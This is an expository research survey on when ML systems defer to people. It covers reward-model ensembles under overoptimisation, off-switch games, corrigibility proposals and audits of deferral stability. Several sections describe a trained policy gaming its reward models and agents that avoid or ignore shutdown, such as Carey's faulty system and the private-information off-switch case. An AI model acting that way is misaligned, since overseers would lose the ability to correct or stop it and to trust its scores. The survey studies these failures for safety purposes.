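The reward models disagreed more when the researchers trained a language model against one of them. The reward models ranked fresh answers at regular intervals, and the correlation between their rankings fell as training went on. It fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. Training moved the language model outside the range of answers the reward models had learned from. If a developer sets a disagreement threshold before this training, it may therefore defer a very different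 share of answers afterwards.

### What an ensemble can repair

The invented table below shows three reward models scoring three answers.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

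If the system has only the sound and off-topic answers, Model 1 and the mean both pick the off-topic one, while the two cautious rules pick the sound one. Any penalty weight *k* above 0.24 is enough to favor the sound answer, because the off-topic answer has a very large spread. The padded answer beats both others under every rule in the table. It has the same spread as the sound answer, so no value of *k* can reverse their order. A system that deferred when the models disagreed would defer on the off-topic answer and keep the padded one.

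In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported that ensembles were mostly successful at reducing overoptimisation, in which an answer's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 7 billion weights as a stand-in for true quality. They also used it to label the training data, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five small reward models that shared their pretraining.

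Best-of-*n* selection from up to 12,500 answers showed no overoptimisation when answers were ranked by the lowest score from several reward models, or by the mean score minus a penalty on the variance. Ranking by the mean alone did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. When the language model was trained against the scores, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance.

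The results were also fairly insensitive to the new settings. Most reasonable weights on the variance worked well, and ensembles of four and five models performed about the same, though ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The researchers consider the lowest-score rule advantageous because it has no hyperparameter to tune, but the number of models acts as a hyperparameter, as it does in RAVL.

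Eisenstein and colleagues found a smaller benefit from ensembles with preferences from real people. They compared summaries chosen by best-of-*n* with summaries from the original model, using a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores did about as well as combining them with more cautious rules. Training against an ensemble could still lower quality, as measured by the larger model, though this was rare with separate pretraining.

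They also found errors that no ensemble removed. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers. The reward models all gave higher scores to answers with these features, as with the padded answer in the table. An ensemble's spread is most informative for cases like those in its training data, and training can lead the language model to produce answers that all the members score wrongly in the same direction.

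The two studies probably differ because their reward models had different errors. Randomly reversed labels don't favour long answers or lists, so ensemble members trained with different seeds may fit that noise differently, and a cautious rule can remove much of it. Human preferences contain real patterns, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, which every member can learn and exaggerate. The insensitivity that Coste and colleagues found may therefore not extend to errors that all members share.

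Combining reward models also requires a common zero point. The formula for preferences uses only differences between scores, so one model can give two answers 5 and 4 while another gives them 0 and −1. Both imply the same preference, but the standard deviation for each answer is 2.5, and a system with a threshold on disagreement would defer both. The lowest-score rule would always use the second model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

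### Errors that all the judges share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the error an ensemble can reveal. Suppose *J* judges, which may be reward models or language models prompted to give scores, have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. After the removal of any constant differences between the judges,

variance of the average error = σ²(1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

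expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*.

The variance of the judges' average and their disagreement add up to σ², the error variance of a single judge. With four judges and σ² = 1, independent errors give the average a variance of 0.25 and a disagreement of 0.75. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance rises to 0.925 and the disagreement falls to 0.075. The judges then appear to agree almost completely when their average is least reliable, so a system that defers when judges disagree would keep most of its worst errors.

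Analyzing the scores alone cannot fix this, because if every judge gives an answer two extra points, the scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as a verified solution or a person's assessment.

In their tests on real models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors were equally large, that would imply an average correlation of about 0.56 between those errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. Adding judges of the same kind would therefore cost more without making the average much more reliable.

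Searching through more answers makes the remaining error worse, because the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be one the judges overrate. Under assumptions about how large errors can be, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overstatement has an upper limit, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Going from 4 answers to 32 raises this limit by 58% if the judges have no constant bias. The actual overstatement may grow more slowly than the limit.

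The researchers also tested every possible panel of five judges on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. The mean of all five judges picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the judge that had done best on separate problems picked one for 9. Three rules that combined the scores in more elaborate ways each picked one for 13, but a difference of one problem from the mean is too small to rank the rules. There is better evidence that averaging reduces inflated scores, which fell clearly when the researchers went from one judge to five.

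Outside evidence also has errors. The researchers used two other learned judges as standards of quality, and the two judges' scores had a rank correlation with each other of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about an ensemble depending on which judge they checked it against.

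## Agents that defer because they are uncertain about the goal

In the systems described so far, the developer makes the system defer by setting a threshold or a penalty. Another proposal is to give an agent the goal of doing what a person wants without telling it exactly what she wants. The person then has information the agent needs, so letting her decide can serve the agent's goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this gives an agent a reason to leave its off switch working.

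### The off-switch game

The agent can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows *U*, while the agent has only a probability distribution over *U*. Switching off is worth 0. For example, suppose an office assistant could cancel a subscription that looks unused. *U* is positive if the owner no longer needs it and negative if she does.

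Without asking, the agent can get the larger of E[*U*], the average of *U*, and 0. If it asks and the owner chooses well, it gets *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise. Therefore

value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The agent's gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. This result depends on the owner's choice reflecting *U*. If the off switch worked at random, the agent would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

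Suppose the agent's distribution is normal, with a positive mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Asking changes the outcome only when *U* is negative, because otherwise the owner allows what the agent would have done anyway. The value of deferring is therefore the average loss avoided:

value of deferring = *s* φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. With *m* = 1 and *s* = 1, *U* is negative 15.9% of the time, by 0.525 on average, which gives 0.083. With *s* = 0.5, it is negative only 2.3% of the time, by 0.19 on average, which gives 0.004. If interrupting the owner costs 0.02, the first agent asks and the second acts. The switch comes at *s* = 0.67.

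An estimator setting alone can determine whether the assistant asks its owner or acts. Lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.2, which halves the spread in the simplest network, would make the assistant stop asking even though it had learned nothing new about its owner. Underestimating the spread causes a larger loss here than overestimating it. If the correct spread is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the assistant acts and loses 0.063 per decision on average. If the correct spread is 0.5 and the estimate is 1, the assistant asks needlessly and loses 0.016.

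Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an agent more uncertain about the goal than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces. That value is highest when the spread of the agent's beliefs matches that of the correct posterior, the distribution that follows from the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

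### People who make mistakes

Deferring is less attractive to an agent when the person it defers to sometimes chooses wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. The last column of the table uses the simpler assumption of a fixed error rate and shows how often the owner can err before acting becomes better than asking, even if asking takes no time or effort.

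| Mean *m* | Spread *s* | Value of deferring | Decision if asking costs 0.02 | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | ask | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 | act | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.008 | act | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.017 | act | 7% |

Halving the spread thus cuts the tolerable error rate from 7% to 0.4%. Overstating the mean by 1 has the same effect.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. For example, the assistant may have read a notice that makes cancelling worthwhile, while the owner, who hasn't seen it, would refuse. Limited communication between the two can make the agent defer less.

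### Where the spread comes from

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the agent's distribution over the person's utility as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the agent learn it from the person's choices. In their example, the agent learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from comparisons such as "6.5 is better than 3.5". It fits a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over possible curves. The prior depends on a chosen kernel, which determines how far and how quickly the curves vary. The agent then uses the posterior to decide whether to act, defer or do nothing. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

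They assume that both players know the kernel and the level of noise in the person's choices. A developer would have to choose both, along with one of the paper's three approximations to the posterior. Comparisons also show only the order of the recipes, not how much better one is than another, so the prior sets the scale of the learned utilities. If the choices are noise-free and the prior mean is zero, a prior one-fifth as wide makes both *m* and *s* one-fifth as large. This takes the agent from the first row of the table to the last, where it no longer asks. A fixed cost of asking therefore means little without reference to that scale.

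### Obedience when the model leaves something out

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step, uses it to learn what the person values, and then decides whether to follow it. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. If the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best.

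The researchers then gave simulated robots the wrong features. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still gained as much in the end.

Wide uncertainty about the weights does not protect a robot against a feature missing from its model. For example, a robot can take a route of 10, 12 or 15 kilometres, and a person orders it to take the 12-kilometre one because it avoids a dangerous junction. If the robot's model contains only length, either the shortest or the longest route is best, whatever weight length has. The robot therefore never follows the order, however uncertain it is about the weight. If the model also includes junctions, some weights make the 12-kilometre route best.

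The effect of assuming the wrong error rate for the person depends on how the robot estimates the weights. If it uses the weights that best explain the orders, it picks the same actions whatever rate it assumes, because a different rate only multiplies all the weights by the same number. If it averages over the posterior, it may pick different actions, because the assumed rate changes how much the orders count relative to the prior. Even in the first case, the assumed rate changes the size of the robot's estimated values, so it could affect whether the robot defers if the robot compared those values with a fixed penalty for asking.

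Milli and colleagues also propose a way to check whether the robot's model has the right features. The robot obeys each of the first ten orders and records whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If the features are right, the share of orders it would have obeyed should be close to one. If the share is much lower, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

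### Errors that the agent does not consider

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a mistake that this check would miss. Suppose a system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It sees the person repeatedly choose what looks like a single action, so it predicts her choices perfectly and passes. If the good action is shutting down, the system will ignore every shutdown order afterwards.

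Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows θ and can convey it through her orders. In one system out of ten, the minus sign has become a plus. When θ is 1, the faulty system calculates a value of 54 for an action that is worth −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected value by 2.5, while all the other cases together can add at most 1.45. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help. The faulty system may be uncertain about θ, but it assigns no probability to an error in the formula, so it compares 54 with the 0 it would get from shutting down and carries on.

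Carey chose numbers that make a rare fault outweigh everything else, so the example shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. It is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when that assumption is false.

Carey says that a wrong prior could cause the same problem but does not work out a case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes one in which a person and a robot build a structure from blocks. The robot learns the person's goal only from actions that would be less suitable under another goal. If it initially assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to the wrong structure, nothing the person can do will stop it from building that structure.

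### Errors in the assumed model of human behaviour

An agent that learns goals from behaviour also needs a model of how people act on their goals. Suppose someone takes a small reward nearby instead of a larger one far away because she is impatient. An agent that assumes she is patient will conclude that she doesn't value the distant reward much. This mistake shifts *m*, and a large enough shift changes whether the agent defers.

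In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate treat a wrong behavioural model as harmless if the agent still learns a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, or at least has the same best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

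Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first prove a similar negative result. For any set of observed continuous actions, there is a pattern of human behaviour almost identical to the assumed one for which the inferred reward is badly wrong. But that pattern has to differ from the model at exactly the observed actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. If the probability of each action varies smoothly enough with the reward parameters, they prove that

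average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × model error.

Here *c* measures how sharply behaviour depends on the parameters, and the model error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour. The limit applies to the squared error, so making the model error 100 times smaller lowers the limit on the typical error only tenfold. With a model error of 0.01, the limit on the typical error is 0.1 if *c* is 2, but 1 if *c* is 0.02, and a limit of 1 is useless for a parameter between 0 and 1.

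They tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and on a policy trained to imitate ten real people landing a simulated spacecraft. In every test, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the person improved. This is good evidence that ordinary biases don't cause sudden failures, but each task had only one unknown parameter, such as the position of the landing pad. They also describe a simple navigation problem that violates their smoothness condition. They measured errors in the parameters rather than in later behaviour, because in some environments a small error in the reward can have large effects.

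### Bounding harm over many theories

An agent can consider every plausible theory of the world, rather than rely on one estimate, and act only if none predicts much harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove a guarantee for such a rule. The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects an action if any kept theory puts the probability of harm above a set limit. The setting α controls caution, as the penalty weight on a value estimate does, but a smaller α means more caution.

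Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and predict harm with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.60. The limit is 0.10.

| α | Theories kept | Highest predicted harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | first | 0.01 | act |
| 0.1 | first and second | 0.05 | act |
| 0.03 | all three | 0.60 | reject |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is just under 0.05, so a rule based on the average would also allow the action.

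The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior probability above zero. If α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest predicted harm is never below the true probability of harm. The developer doesn't know which theory is true, so they may not know how small α has to be. Dividing the possibilities into more theories also tends to give each theory a smaller prior, which requires a smaller α.

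Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 90% guarantee required an α below about 0.0001. Over 10,000 rounds for each setting, values of α near 1 led to frequent explosions, while values near 0 blocked almost every action and earned little reward. For values in between, the rule did about as well as one based on the average prediction. The limit on harm also affected the results. A limit of 0.1 allowed many explosions even when the rule used the true theory, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

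The researchers list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. They expect realistic systems to estimate the posterior with a neural network, so the set of theories would depend on that network's settings as well as on α.

### Deference as a rule

Developers could instead require an agent to obey shutdown orders regardless of its estimates. In Carey's example, hard-coding this rule raises the achievable average from below zero to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one.

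The rule fails if the faulty system can avoid the situation where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes working systems shut down too, so they achieve nothing. Carey also tried giving the system a reward equal to what it expected to lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the button brought a slight loss and failed when it brought a slight gain, so the outcome again depended on a small difference in estimated value.

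Newer proposals change the agent's preferences more thoroughly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses separate reward terms to make an agent defer in a one-round off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Nayebi with proving that strictly ranked goals, where no gain on a lower goal can outweigh a loss on a higher one, can make an agent defer without uncertainty about preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal to give the agent no preference between shorter and longer runs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. It also objects that the off-switch result only covers agents that already aim at what people want, which nobody knows how to ensure.

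Such rules remove the dependence on *s* but also the benefit of overruling a mistaken order. In the first row of the table for the off-switch game, an owner who chooses wrongly 20% of the time gets 0.85 on average if the assistant always defers, compared with 1 if it always acts. With a spread of 0.5 and an owner who never errs, asking every time reduces the payoff by a net 0.016 per decision.

A rule about obeying orders also doesn't determine when the agent should ask. An assistant could always stop when told to, but ask only when the value of deferring exceeds 0.02. If its estimator gives a spread of 0.5, it will still cancel the subscription without asking, and the owner can't stop a cancellation she doesn't know about.

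## Tests that reveal fragile deferral decisions

A developer can measure how fragile a system's deferral decisions are by rebuilding the system with other reasonable settings and counting the cases it treats differently. Standard test results can't measure this. Suppose an eye clinic's model diagnoses two patients correctly but defers one of them to a specialist, and a retrained model swaps their confidence scores. Accuracy, calibration error and the risk-coverage curve stay the same, but the specialist now sees the patient the first model didn't defer.

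### An audit in order

1. Before looking at any results, list the settings a competent developer could have chosen, with a range for each.
2. Retrain the chosen model with several seeds, changing nothing else. The flip rate between these copies is the noise floor.
3. Change one setting at a time, with several seeds for each value, and then try combinations.
4. Prepare every retrained model as the clinic would before using it, including any recalibration and any new threshold.
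5. Compare the decisions case by case.
6. Repeat the comparison on data from another source, such as a different camera or hospital.

Two models with different dropout rates also differ in the random parts of training, so the audit needs to measure how many deferral decisions change from that randomness alone. Using the same seed doesn't remove this difference, because changing the rate changes which units drop out, and training soon diverges. If the system leaves dropout on in use, the developer should also score the same photographs twice with one network to see how many decisions change from random dropout alone.

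Resetting the threshold after changing a model setting can affect deferrals more than the change itself. For example, a higher dropout rate widens the spread of the model's predictions, so the old threshold would defer many more patients. If the clinic always resets its threshold after retraining, the audit should too, or it will count changed decisions that would not occur in practice. The audit should also use the same validation cases for every model, because a new sample would move the threshold even if the model stayed the same. A separate comparison using the old threshold would show what happens if someone changes the setting but forgets to reset the threshold.

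Counting flips on new data doesn't require diagnoses, because a flip is just a case where two models make different deferral decisions. A clinic can count flips on the first thousand photographs from a new camera before any specialist has graded them, but it can't tell from the count which model is right.

### Comparing two models

In a hypothetical test, two models each defer 200 of 1,000 patients. If both defer 170 of the same patients, each defers 30 that the other keeps, so the models disagree on 60 patients. The overlap is the number of patients both models defer divided by the number that at least one defers, here 170/230.

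| Comparison | Deferred by both | Flip rate | Overlap | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | 170 | 6% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Two dropout rates | 140 | 12% | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated choices | 40 | 32% | 0.11 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution. Even at a rank correlation of 0.96, one model does not defer 15% of the patients that the other defers. The correlation can be high despite this disagreement because it covers all 1,000 patients, most of whom are far from the threshold.

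The flip rate can look low because a system rarely defers. If two models each defer 2% of patients, the flip rate can't exceed 4%, even if they have no deferred patients in common and the overlap is therefore 0. But the overlap is only meaningful when the models defer at equal rates. If one model defers 100 patients and another defers the same 100 plus 100 more, the overlap is only 0.5, although both rank the same 100 patients first. A developer should therefore calculate the overlap with thresholds set so that each model defers the same share of patients, and separately report the share each model defers at the fixed threshold the clinic would use.

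A developer can estimate how many decisions a shift of a given size would flip by measuring the share of cases near the threshold, which takes only one model. The developer still has to retrain to learn how large a shift to expect.

The developer can separate the effect of a setting from that of the seed by splitting the variance of a patient's score. Suppose the clinic tries four dropout rates with five seeds each. One patient's scores have a variance of 0.0004 between seeds at the same rate, and her average scores at the four rates have a variance of 0.0010. Seed noise contributes 0.0004/5 = 0.00008 to the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.00092 for the dropout rate. The rate accounts for 0.00092/(0.00092 + 0.0004), or 70%, of the total. With one seed per rate, the clinic could not have told the two effects apart. Even a large effect does not change the deferral decision for a patient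 whose scores all lie on the same side of the threshold.

### How many retrainings?

Two runs give an unbiased estimate of the average flip rate, but they miss most of the patients whose decisions depend on the seed. If a share *q* of all possible runs decides a case differently from the rest, then *n* runs include both decisions with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *q*ⁿ.

| Share of runs that decide differently | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
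|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | nearly 100% | 6 |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

A conflict that appears in one run out of a hundred has only an 87% chance of showing up at least once in 200 runs, the number of neural networks that Dusenberry and colleagues trained on hospital data.

The same flip rate can correspond to very different numbers of affected patients. If each run defers a case with probability *q*, two runs disagree on it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A flip rate of 6% could therefore come from 120 patients in 1,000 who are deferred in half of all runs, or from 333 whose decision differs from their usual one in a tenth of runs. Twenty runs would reveal conflicting decisions for practically all of the 120, or for about 293 of the 333. The number of patients with any conflict also keeps growing as the developer adds runs, so it is hard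 to interpret without the number of runs.

Testing whether a setting matters at all takes at least four seeds for each value. Suppose a developer trains five networks at each of two dropout rates and finds that pairs with different rates disagree more than pairs with the same rate. There are 126 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five. If the rate made no difference, each division would be equally likely to show the largest gap in disagreement, so the real one would do so less than 1% of the time. With four networks at each rate, there are 35 divisions, and the chance is about 3%. With three, there are only ten, so even the clearest possible result could arise by luck 10% of the time.

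### Combinations of settings

Changing one setting at a time can miss changes in the deferral decision that appear only when several settings change together. Suppose a patient's uncertainty score is 0.15 and the system defers above 0.20. If a higher dropout rate and a larger network each add 0.03, neither change alone leads the system to defer her case, but both together raise the score to 0.21 and it does. Settings can also interact, as in the sepsis study, where the effect of longer time steps depended on the type of network.

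A multiverse analysis runs every combination of settings and reports all the results. Psychologists use this method when there are many defensible ways to process the same data. With three dropout rates, two architectures, two image sizes and two weight penalties, there are 24 combinations, or 120 runs with five seeds each. Changing one setting at a time takes only 30 runs, but the full analysis shows the clinic what share of the combinations would defer each patient.

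That share isn't a probability, because it depends on what the developer lists. Adding three nearly identical architectures would give more weight to the decisions they have in common without adding any evidence. If 120 runs are too many, a random sample of combinations will reveal the more common conflicts.

### How the choice of ranges can mislead

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of training algorithms on CIFAR-10. When they tuned only the learning rate, simpler algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent beat Adam, which adapts the size of its steps to each weight. When they also tuned a constant in Adam's formula, all the algorithms did about equally well. The best values of that constant were between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so large that Adam hardly adapts its steps any more, which makes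 the tie less surprising.

Both searches were reasonable, but they led to opposite conclusions. Confidence intervals did not show that the conclusion could change, because they reflect variation within one search and not the choice of what to search.

An audit of deferral decisions can mislead in the same way. A team will probably report that its decisions are stable if it compares dropout rates of 0.19 and 0.21, and unstable if it compares 0.05 and 0.5. This is the reason to fix the ranges before seeing any results.

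Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a researcher should accept a conclusion only if an imagined demon could not have produced the opposite one. The demon may choose any permitted search ranges and seeds but has a limited computing budget. They prove that this standard is met by a version of random search in which the researcher splits one long search into several shorter ones and draws a conclusion only if all of them agree. The proof assumes a limit on how much the permitted search distributions can differ, so someone still has to decide which ranges are reasonable.

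They tried a looser version of the test on the same comparison, with 200 runs per algorithm. They drew 11 results at random, took the majority conclusion, and repeated this 10,000 times. In about 79% of the draws, the majority conclusion was that gradient descent was no better than Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, while one who requires 80% would draw none. The required level of agreement is therefore another setting to fix in advance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats the advice to state how one chose the search, and warns that a reproducible result can still be brittle.

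### Picking the best seed

A developer who retrains a model ten times may want to deploy the copy that did best. Le and Cao (2026) examined this choice in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, using a property other than deferral. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping once a network reached 99.4% accuracy. For 100 test images per network, they ran a program that tries to prove that no pixel changes within a set limit can alter the network's answer.

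The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one value of the limit, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed to improve this share by 2 to 10 points. None of the papers reported a confidence interval, so some of those improvements may be due to the seed.

Le and Cao argue that picking the best network turns the seed into a hyperparameter tuned after the test. They are replying to a, developer who could argue that the choice is legitimate because each proof concerns one particular network and remains valid for it. Tuning the seed this way inflates the test result. If ten networks are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.5 points better than it is.

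Whether a seed that did well on some images also did well on others depended on the data. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. On the digits, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every limit. On photographs of Mars's surface, where the task was to recognise frost, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. At a correlation of 0.31, a network would keep, on average, less than a third of its lead on new images.

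The evidence from Mars is weak, however. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. At most of the limits, the networks' results had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. If each proof succeeded or failed independently, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points among equally robust networks. The spread on the digits is far too large for chance to explain.

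For deferral, a developer can avoid the inflated result by choosing the seed on validation cases and reporting the result on separate cases. If the best copy also does better than the others on the separate cases, the developer has a real reason to prefer it. The developer should still report the flip rate between copies, since some patients would have received a different decision under another seed.

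### Cheaper tests and their blind spots

Retraining a large network 120 times may be impractical. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) offers a faster way to find models that perform about equally well. The method takes one trained network, switches off random parts of it or multiplies its weights by random noise, and keeps only the altered copies whose loss stays within the tolerance. Monte Carlo dropout, by contrast, uses every altered copy, including those that perform too poorly to deploy.

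The amount of dropout determines how many copies qualify. For a linear model with squared error, dropout at rate *p* increases the average loss by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), compared with the same model with every weight multiplied by 1 − *p*. Raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.1 makes this extra loss about nine times as large. The paper also proves an upper limit on the extra loss for deeper networks, which helps a developer choose how much noise to add.

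On six financial and medical datasets, using a network with one hidden layer, dropout produced each model 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining. It usually found more conflicting predictions than retraining did at the same tolerance. The direct search that Hsu and du Pin Calmon introduced found still more, but took over 1,000 times as long as dropout.

With very large networks, dropout may produce only models close to the original and find fewer conflicts than retraining. The paper suggests retraining a few times and applying dropout to each copy. Its experiments compared predictions rather than deferrals, so to test deferrals a developer would have to apply the deferral rule to each altered network. The method also doesn't test the effect of changing the architecture or image size.

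Local prior sensitivity uses a derivative to estimate how much a small change in the prior would change an uncertainty score. In the one-number example used for ensembles, the variance is 1/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* is the strength of the prior. Its derivative with respect to *k* is −1/(*n* + *k*)². The table lists the effect of raising *k* from 1 to 4, as estimated from that derivative.

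| Observations | Variance at *k* = 1 | Predicted at *k* = 4 | Actual at *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00990 | 0.00961 | 0.00962 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

With 100 observations the prediction is almost exact, but with one observation it is a negative variance, which is impossible. The shortcut therefore works well only for familiar cases. It also can't be used to compare two kinds of network, because no small change turns one into the other.

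Influence functions estimate how a model would change if the developer removed one training case. The estimate for *n* cases is

change in the weights ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × gradient of the removed case's loss,

where *H* is the matrix of curvatures of the average training loss. A clinic could use this to find patients whose deferral depends on a handful of old photographs, including mislabelled ones. When the model is just an average of *n* numbers, the formula understates the true change by a share 1/*n*, which is 1% with 100 numbers and 50% with two. So it too is least accurate where data are scarce. For a deep network, it also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss and that retraining would return to nearly the same place, which a new seed gives no reason to expect.

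### Errors that every copy shares

A low flip rate means that retraining rarely changes the decisions, but the decisions may still be wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five reasons why a model may differ from the truth:

- the model is too simple
- the training method has a systematic bias
- the training sample happened to contain certain cases
- training has random parts
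- the data have changed since training

Retraining on the same data with new seeds varies only the random parts of training. The developer also has to retrain on different samples of the records to capture the effect of the sample. A clinic can use the resulting flip rate to better judge what another hospital's model might have decided.

Retraining with the same method, however many times, does not reveal a bias in that method. Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data, for which they knew the true curve. In one region, the curve was hard to learn and the outcomes had almost no noise. Regularisation kept every member of an ensemble away from the true curve there, so their errors were similar. As a result, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, and its estimate of outcome noise included the error. Few deferral decisions for such cases would change in a seed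 audit. A larger network or weaker regularisation might expose the problem, which is another reason to vary more than the seed.

### Tests of epistemic calibration

Some newer tests use real outcomes to check whether an ensemble's spread is believable. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether some weighted average of the members' probabilities is calibrated, where the weights may differ from case to case. A small network learns the weights on one set of cases, and the test measures the weighted average's calibration error on another set. The test then replaces the real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the weighted average's probabilities and measures the error again, many times. If the real error is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones, the ensemble fails.

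Failing the test is good evidence that the true probabilities don't all lie within the ensemble's range, but passing is much weaker evidence that they do. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one giving every patient a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.6, while the true probability is 0.1 for half the patients and 0.7 for the rest. The plain average of the two members is 0.4 for everyone, which matches the overall rate. The ensemble is therefore calibrated by the test's definition, although its range contains neither true probability.

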